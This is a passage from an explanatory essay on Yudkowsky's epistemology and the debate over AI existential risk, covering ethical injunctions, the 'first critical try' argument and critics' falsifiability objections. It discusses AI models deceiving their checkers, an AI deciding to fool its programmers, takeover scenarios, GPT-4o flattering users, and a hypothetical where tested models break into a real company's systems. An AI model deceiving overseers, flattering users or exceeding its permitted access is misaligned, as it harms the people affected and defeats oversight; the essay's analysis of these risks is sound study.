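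One interviewee, the AI researcher Jessica Taylor, described how distrust could lead there. Rationalists often think society reasons badly, including in its ordinary trust in experts, so they try to work things out for themselves, and some aren't able to do it well. Others look for somebody who can. Taylor said they do hand their thinking over to other people, "but not to the typical authorities". Brennan thinks this can leave them more vulnerable to a charismatic leader than trusting the experts would have. When somebody objected to the behavior of the leader of a third group, Black Lotus, he would consult several followers and send the one who agreed with him to talk to the objector.

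The groups that did better had some outside measure of success. At Leverage, the teams with practical projects, such as launching a cryptocurrency, stayed more functional than those that spent ten hours at a time analyzing one another's minds. This fits Yudkowsky's claim that in Science, experiments can lead people to correct mistakes they would never correct on their own.

But Brennan's article can't be used to fill in the table, because Brennan looked for groups that had gone wrong, which is Yudkowsky's selection problem in reverse. One interviewee suspected that rationalists are no more dysfunctional than other people, only more interesting when they are. Many members were also poor, isolated or mentally ill before they joined. People who replaced the experts with a guru weren't following the post either, since it warns against seeking reassurance. Brennan also credits rationalists with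 recognizing early the importance of masks and COVID-19. So there have been good and bad results, as Hanson predicted, but nobody knows in what proportion.

### Rules to keep against your own reasoning

Brennan ends by suggesting that rationalists talk more about "ethical injunctions", things you should not do even if you have a really good argument for doing them. The phrase comes from Yudkowsky, who defended such rules in *Ethical Injunctions* in October 2008, five months after telling readers that no set of rules would keep them safe.

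One of Yudkowsky's reasons for favoring shared rules is that human judgment is corrupt in predictable ways. In *Ends Don't Justify Means (Among Humans)*, he suggests that people evolved to believe sincerely that they are seizing power for everyone's good, and then to use it for themselves. So when someone concludes that they should rob a bank for the greater good, their reasoning is more likely to be wrong than right.

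The arithmetic is the same as in the screening test. Suppose that robbing the bank is right in one case out of 1,000, that people always recognize that case, and that bad reasoning convinces them to rob the bank in 5% of the others. They will decide to rob it about 51 times and be right once. Yudkowsky's other reason is that some actions, such as deceiving yourself, occasionally lead to disasters that nobody included in the calculation.

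Yudkowsky argues that correcting for all this and then calculating again may not help, because the correction may be corrupt too. He imagines a half-built AI with a rule to shut itself down if it ever decides that it ought to fool its programmers. The rule works only if the AI cannot reconsider, since whatever corrupted its decision would probably corrupt its review of that decision too.

The two posts are consistent on the main point, since Yudkowsky doesn't say that injunctions guarantee anything, and he doubts he could endorse one that held in every possible case. For example, he can't bring himself to condemn the Norwegian saboteurs who sank a ferry in 1944 to keep heavy water from the Nazi atomic program. They didn't warn the watchman who had helped them, and eighteen people died. Both posts also assume that people can't see what their own minds are doing. If no method is safe, a person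 has more reason to keep a few rules that don't depend on reasoning well at the time.

The two posts are harder to reconcile in tone. In the first, Yudkowsky tells readers to live "without any trustworthy defenses", while in the second he is horrified at people who throw away their last defense against themselves. He also makes the same case for ethics that he had made for Science, that a rule can be wiser than the person who wants to break it. He therefore needs to explain why people should trust their own reasoning about quantum mechanics but not about bank robbery.

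Part of the answer is that a mistake about quantum mechanics hurts nobody. Yudkowsky could add that bank robbers profit from their conclusions, though it is also pleasant to think you understand something most physicists do not. *Ethical Injunctions* contains a rough test. Yudkowsky says that people who think they have outgrown their ethics always seem to argue for more leniency, whereas he has had to become stricter than his parents or Richard Feynman taught him to be. By that test, he was right to give up his theory of consciousness before anyone had tested it. The test is less helpful for many-worlds. Yudkowsky accepts many-worlds because he thinks his standard is stricter than that of Science, but to Pigliucci that standard looks like a way of doing without the data.

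## Acting on AI risk before experiment can settle it

Yudkowsky makes no argument about AI risk in the post, and mentions artificial intelligence only once, in a list of fields to study that includes probability theory and social psychology. The link to AI risk comes from his other essays, in which he asks what happens when someone follows the rules of science on a question where the first wrong answer kills everyone.

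### Questions with no cheap test

*When Science Can't Help*, published on Read the Sequences three days before the post, responds to a reader called Gray Area, who had asked why Yudkowsky cared about untestable questions. Yudkowsky replied that Science seldom gets easily tested questions wrong. He was worried about questions that nobody can test now but whose answers will have large, definite effects later.

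Yudkowsky's main example is cryonics, freezing the dead in the hope that future technology can revive them. Many people dismiss it because nobody has been revived. He says that missing evidence counts against a claim only as far as you would expect to see it if the claim were true. If snake oil cured cancer, doctors would be reporting recoveries, so their silence counts heavily against it. But suppose, to invent a figure, that even if cryonics will eventually work, there is only a 1% chance that someone would have revived a frozen mammal by now. The lack of a revival then has a likelihood ratio of 0.99, which hardly changes the odds.

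Cryonics is "not proven" by the standards of Science, and Yudkowsky doesn't say that this judgment is wrong. People who treat it as a rejection are drawing their own conclusion. But a dying person has to choose before anyone can prove whether cryonics works. Yudkowsky repeats a comparison between waiting for that proof and refusing to get into an ambulance until it has reached the hospital. The comparison is generous to cryonics, since ambulances are known to reach hospitals, while no one has yet been revived after cryonic preservation.

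The essay ends with a joke in which your theory is disproved because your entire species has died out. The joke is that science now requires you to give up the theory, but you can try another hypothesis next time. Yudkowsky doesn't mention AI there, but the joke contains much of his later argument about AI risk, because a test only helps if somebody survives to read the result.

People who fear advanced AI don't expect a weak model to kill everyone, so the fact that none has done so is little evidence against their theory. It is no evidence for the theory either, so even though they can explain why no experiment supports it, they still need some other reason to believe it.

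### His own plans for building AI

Four months later, in *The Magnitude of His Own Folly*, Yudkowsky (2008) applied the lesson to himself. He writes that in late 2002 he looked back at his 1997 plans for building AI, which he had made at about the age when he came up with his theory of consciousness. He concluded that the plans would have been deadly, so far as they were coherent enough to do anything.

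Yudkowsky was nowhere near having code to run, but he refused to take comfort from this, because he had intended to go ahead. By 2001 he had accepted that an AI would have to be friendly to people, and he had careful arguments for tolerating the risk of a fundamental mistake. But he didn't feel that the mistake could really happen. He compares himself to a teenager who knows that people die in car accidents but doesn't wear a seat belt.

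If Yudkowsky had spent ten years looking for quantum coherence in neurons, he would have lost ten years and learned that he was wrong, but a mistake with the AI might have killed him before he learned of it. In *The Magnitude of His Own Folly*, he says that you can follow the rules of science, run the best project available, have excellent arguments for going ahead, and still be killed. He thought that, ignorant as he was, he could only have been saved by refusing to go on until he knew positively that it was safe.

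Taken literally, this rule would stop almost everything. A commenter, Alex U, pointed out that there is some chance that even the water wheel leads to humanity's downfall. The rule makes sense only if there is a particular reason to suspect disaster. Yudkowsky thought he had one because very few of the possible AI designs would be safe. To him, people who said he couldn't be sure they would fail sounded like people asking how he could be sure they wouldn't win the lottery. He may be right that few designs are safe, but that is a claim about AI, and his argument about methods doesn't support it.

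Shane Legg, who later co-founded the AI company DeepMind, objected that someone who tries to make AI safe without a concrete design will probably miss important things. He also thought the work would take so long that a less careful project would finish first. Vladimir Nesov replied that there is no point in reaching a bad outcome faster. Yudkowsky replied that engineers cannot add safety to a finished AI, so research on safety is already research on AI. Neither reply fully answers Legg's first point, which is stronger now that researchers have real systems to study.

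Another commenter, Cormac, asked how far Yudkowsky's gross past failures had lowered his confidence in his current thinking. The May post makes this question hard for him, because someone who has twice felt safe and been badly wrong has reason to doubt his later conclusions too, including the conclusion that AI is very dangerous.

### Mistrust as a starting point

In *Deep atheism and AI risk* (2024), Joe Carlsmith quotes the post's warning that you are never safe. He calls Yudkowsky's outlook "deep atheism". As Carlsmith reads him, Yudkowsky goes beyond an ordinary atheist's distrust of God and also stops trusting nature, traditions, teachers and, in the end, intelligence itself. On this view, intelligence helps an agent get what it wants but not work out what is worth wanting, so a brilliant machine need not be kind.

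Carlsmith traces some of this pessimism to a rule of thumb about priors. Only a few of the many ways things can turn out are good by human standards, so the rule is to guess, before looking, that a given thing isn't good. He accepts this as a starting point for many ideas of what is good, but says that evidence can quickly make it irrelevant. For example, he can point to his car even though most arrangements of atoms are not cars.

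He also thinks Yudkowsky conflates two claims. The first is that reality could be as bad as the evidence allows, which any Bayesian should accept. The second is that a particular thing deserves a particular amount of mistrust, which people can find out only by looking at it. The post supports the first claim, but the case for AI risk needs the second. Nielsen (2025), in *Notes on deep atheism*, suggests that personal tragedies and encounters with nature's brutality can change how far someone trusts the universe, often by changing their instincts more than their scientific beliefs. If so, two people could look at the same AI and disagree for reasons that have little to do with the AI.

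### The first critical try

By 2022 Yudkowsky had turned the joke about the extinct species into an explicit argument. People usually learn to do difficult things by failing at them. He thinks they could learn to give a superintelligent AI goals that are safe for people, which is called aligning it, if they had a hundred years and could try again after every failure. But if alignment fails the first time someone runs an AI able to kill everyone, nobody is left to try again. He calls that first run the "first critical try".

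Retries can greatly raise the chance of success, even if nobody learns anything along the way. If each serious attempt has a 10% chance of working, the chance that at least one of 20 independent attempts succeeds is 1 − 0.9^20, or about 88%.

Yudkowsky argues that testing weaker models, however often, can't show researchers how a model behaves when it could succeed at something dangerous. The tests are safe because the models are too weak to do it. To rely on these tests, researchers would have to foresee every serious problem that will appear later, produce it early in weak models, and find a solution that still works in strong ones. One such problem is an AI that behaves well to deceive the people checking it. If deception shows up about as early as the typical problem, about half of the problems will first appear after it does.

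Yudkowsky doesn't think people can wait until they are ready, because he expects about five other groups to gain the ability to destroy the world within two years of the first. In 2008 he seemed to be asking for certainty, but he later said he would accept an AI with less than a 50% chance of killing more than a billion people, if it could do something powerful enough to end the danger. He thought existing methods fell far short of even that standard.

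Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, the president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), made the case to a general audience in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which MIRI announced for release on 16 September 2025. *If someone builds it, will everyone die?*, a review in The Argument, notes that Yudkowsky had been making this argument for almost two decades. In the book, Yudkowsky and Soares also explain why they expect an AI to have bad goals. Developers train an AI instead of writing its goals into it, and the two argue that its goals will match, at best, whatever the training happened to reward.

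### Whether the theory owes predictions

The AI researcher Richard Ngo asked Yudkowsky for the missing support in a September 2021 conversation, one of a series they published. Much of Yudkowsky's case rested on expected utility theory, in which an agent gives each possible outcome a value, multiplies it by the outcome's probability, and chooses the action with the highest total. Yudkowsky expects an AI that can solve many new kinds of problem to plan in roughly this way, and therefore to be very good at achieving whatever goals it has.

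Ngo asked what successful predictions people had made with the theory. Yudkowsky said that its predictions tend to be things everyone already knows, such as that people want some things more than others, or that someone who wants money will look for a way around a rule that stops them from making it. He compared this to evolutionary psychology's prediction that people will enjoy sex, which he said impresses nobody even though organisms could have enjoyed rolling down hills instead.

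Ngo agreed that fitting known facts counts in a theory's favor. But he said people very easily overestimate how well an elegant theory fits what they have already seen, and falsifiable predictions are about the only reliable protection. Yudkowsky replied that there are only two major examples of general intelligence, natural selection and human beings. He said people can either reason carefully about those two or claim to be too humble to do so and then rely on some other theory without admitting it. Ngo thought having so few examples made it worse that nobody had used the theory to predict anything new about them.

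At eighteen, Yudkowsky had a theory of consciousness that made a new prediction but explained nothing already known. Expected utility theory, by contrast, fits much of what people already know but has produced few new predictions about minds. Known facts can support a theory, but almost any theory of the mind would lead you to expect that people want some things more than others, so that fact does little to show that a powerful AI will have deadly goals.

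Yudkowsky told Ngo that he allows for the weakness of his evidence. If he were lost in a forest, he would try to work out which way was north, but it would be a mistake to walk as confidently as if he had a map. This caution is sensible, but his confidence is hard to reconcile with it. When Ngo asked for the chance that some unexpected development, which Yudkowsky calls a miracle, would save humanity, he said it was less than 10%. He explained that much of his pessimism came from how badly prepared people were to use a miracle if one arrived, but his answer is still confident for someone with weak evidence.

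In a later conversation, published in 2022, Ngo and Yudkowsky looked for a test on which they would disagree. Ngo suggested giving someone of low intelligence an economics textbook for a month and comparing their answers with those of GPT-3, then a leading language model. Yudkowsky thought this unfair because GPT-3 had not learned from textbooks. He added that a model could hold its own against an economics professor by paraphrasing the internet and still be unable to do science. Ngo observed that this made it harder to find a test. Yudkowsky also withheld some of the ideas behind his forecasts, because he thought revealing a correct theory of how to build powerful AI would harm the world. Nobody else can check the ideas he withheld.

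### The charge that nothing could refute it

Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) made this complaint in the title of their essay, *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*. They published it on the website of Mechanize, an AI company, and have a stake in the question, since they say their critics accuse them of work that will destroy the world. They found no standard argument for AI doom to answer, so they chose to respond to Yudkowsky and his book with Soares.

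Some of Yudkowsky's forecasts could be proven wrong. He told Ngo he didn't think anyone could get an AI to build a system that makes two strawberries identical down to their cells without the world ending. If somebody does it and people survive, he is wrong. He also said he expected AI to kill everyone before self-driving cars were commercialized. Two months later he changed "expect" to "would not be the least bit surprised if". Driverless taxis now carry paying passengers in several American cities, so the first version was wrong, but almost no outcome could have contradicted the second.

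The more serious worry is that his supporters could count every observation in his favor. If a model misbehaves, they can say this shows that alignment is hard, and if it behaves well, they can say it may be pretending. Bayesian reasoning doesn't allow this. Suppose you give his theory even odds, and think a model would misbehave in some test with 80% probability if the theory is true and 60% if it is false. Misbehavior should raise your probability to about 57%, but good behavior should lower it to 33%. Someone who thinks good behavior is no evidence either way has to say the same about misbehavior.

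Defenders of the book reply that a sound argument from true premises doesn't need an experiment of its own. This is correct, but one of the premises is that training produces dangerous goals, and whether it does is a question of fact. Defenders also complain that critics ask for evidence and then dismiss it as the product of a toy experiment. Some evidence also comes from outside the laboratory. *Mechanize Work's essay on unfalsifiable doom*, a response on LessWrong, gives the example of a version of OpenAI's GPT-4o that flattered its users, which OpenAI's published rules for its models forbid. The example supports the claim that training can reward something other than what the developers wanted, but it doesn't show that the result will be deadly.

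### His own warning about long arguments

Yudkowsky's own warning about errors in long arguments also applies to his case for AI risk. Reason's *Superintelligent AI Is Not Coming To Kill You* makes a similar objection to Yudkowsky and Soares's book, calling its case a "daisy chain of thought experiments" that rests on unexamined premises. The reviewer also thinks that they assume their conclusion when they define intelligence as the work of predicting and steering the world.

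The book's case can be roughly outlined in five steps, far fewer than a hundred: companies build an AI much more capable than people, its goals conflict with human survival, nobody discovers and fixes this in time, the AI tries to take control, and it succeeds. If each step has an 80% chance, given the ones before it, the probability of all five is about 33%. At 90% each, it is about 59%. Either probability would be an excellent reason to be careful, but both are too low to justify the title's claim that everyone dies.

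Yudkowsky can reply that the hopeful view also depends on several things all going right. Researchers have to foresee the later problems, produce them early and find solutions that last. If each has an 80% chance, the chance of managing all three is about 51%. Critics will answer that researchers don't need all three, because an AI built by ordinary methods may turn out well enough anyway. The arithmetic can't settle this, because each side makes the other's view look unlikely by assuming its own outcome is the default, which is disaster for Yudkowsky and safety for his critics.

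An argument can also go wrong when every step is correct. In his old debates with Robin Hanson, Yudkowsky concentrated on AI that would become powerful by improving itself. Companies instead got powerful AI earlier and in a duller way, by using much more computing power. Yudkowsky told Ngo that his argument had not been false, only about a different subject. Ngo answered that it had relied on an unstated premise, that nothing else would come along first and make it less relevant. Yudkowsky agreed, and admitted that he could be wrong about other things in the same way. The surprise did not reassure him, because it meant that AI could advance quickly even without improving itself.

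### Whether the lessons carry over

Soares, who moderated the 2021 conversation, suggested that much of the disagreement was about whether there will be a fairly long period in which AI is useful but not yet deadly, so that people can study it and learn how to align what comes next. Ngo hoped there would be. Yudkowsky doubted it, though he said he would have no right to complain if it happened. Language models now do original mathematics, and people are still alive to study them, which is some evidence for Ngo's view. It doesn't show that what people learn from these models will hold for far more capable ones.

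A LessWrong commenter on *AI as a science and three obstacles to alignment strategies* objected to the idea that AI became less scientific once there were real systems to study. Before that, the commenter said, people judged theories mostly by the status of whoever proposed them. Yudkowsky's early plans are a good example of what can go wrong without real systems. He would answer that people can study a system's behavior without understanding its goals.

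The two sides could also read the same failure differently. Suppose an AI company tests how well its models can break into computer systems. The testers tell the models they are in a simulation, but have connected them to the internet by mistake. The models ignore signs that their surroundings are real and break into another company's systems. They don't try to hide it, and nobody is hurt.

Critics of Yudkowsky could say that this is how science is supposed to work. The models failed visibly, people survived, and the company can now correct both the models and the tests. The models were also trying too hard to do what they had been told, which is very different from plotting against anyone. Yudkowsky's supporters could point out that the testers were wrong about whether the test was contained, and that with a more capable model they might have discovered this too late. Both sides already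 expect some reckless models and careless testers, so an incident like this shouldn't change anyone's view much.

A better test would be to fix this kind of recklessness in one generation of models and see whether the method works unchanged in the next, more capable one. Suppose it works in nine generations running. If the method has the same chance of working each time, and every value of that chance was equally plausible at the start, the probability that it works in the tenth is 10/11, or about 91%. This is the same calculation as for the urn whose maker picked the chance of red at random. Yudkowsky would say that the calculation doesn't apply to the first AI able to kill everyone, because that AI is the first that could gain by dropping its good behavior. His critics would ask why the change should come at exactly that point. Even if they are right that the calculation still applies,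 a 9% chance of failure is very high when the failure could kill everyone.
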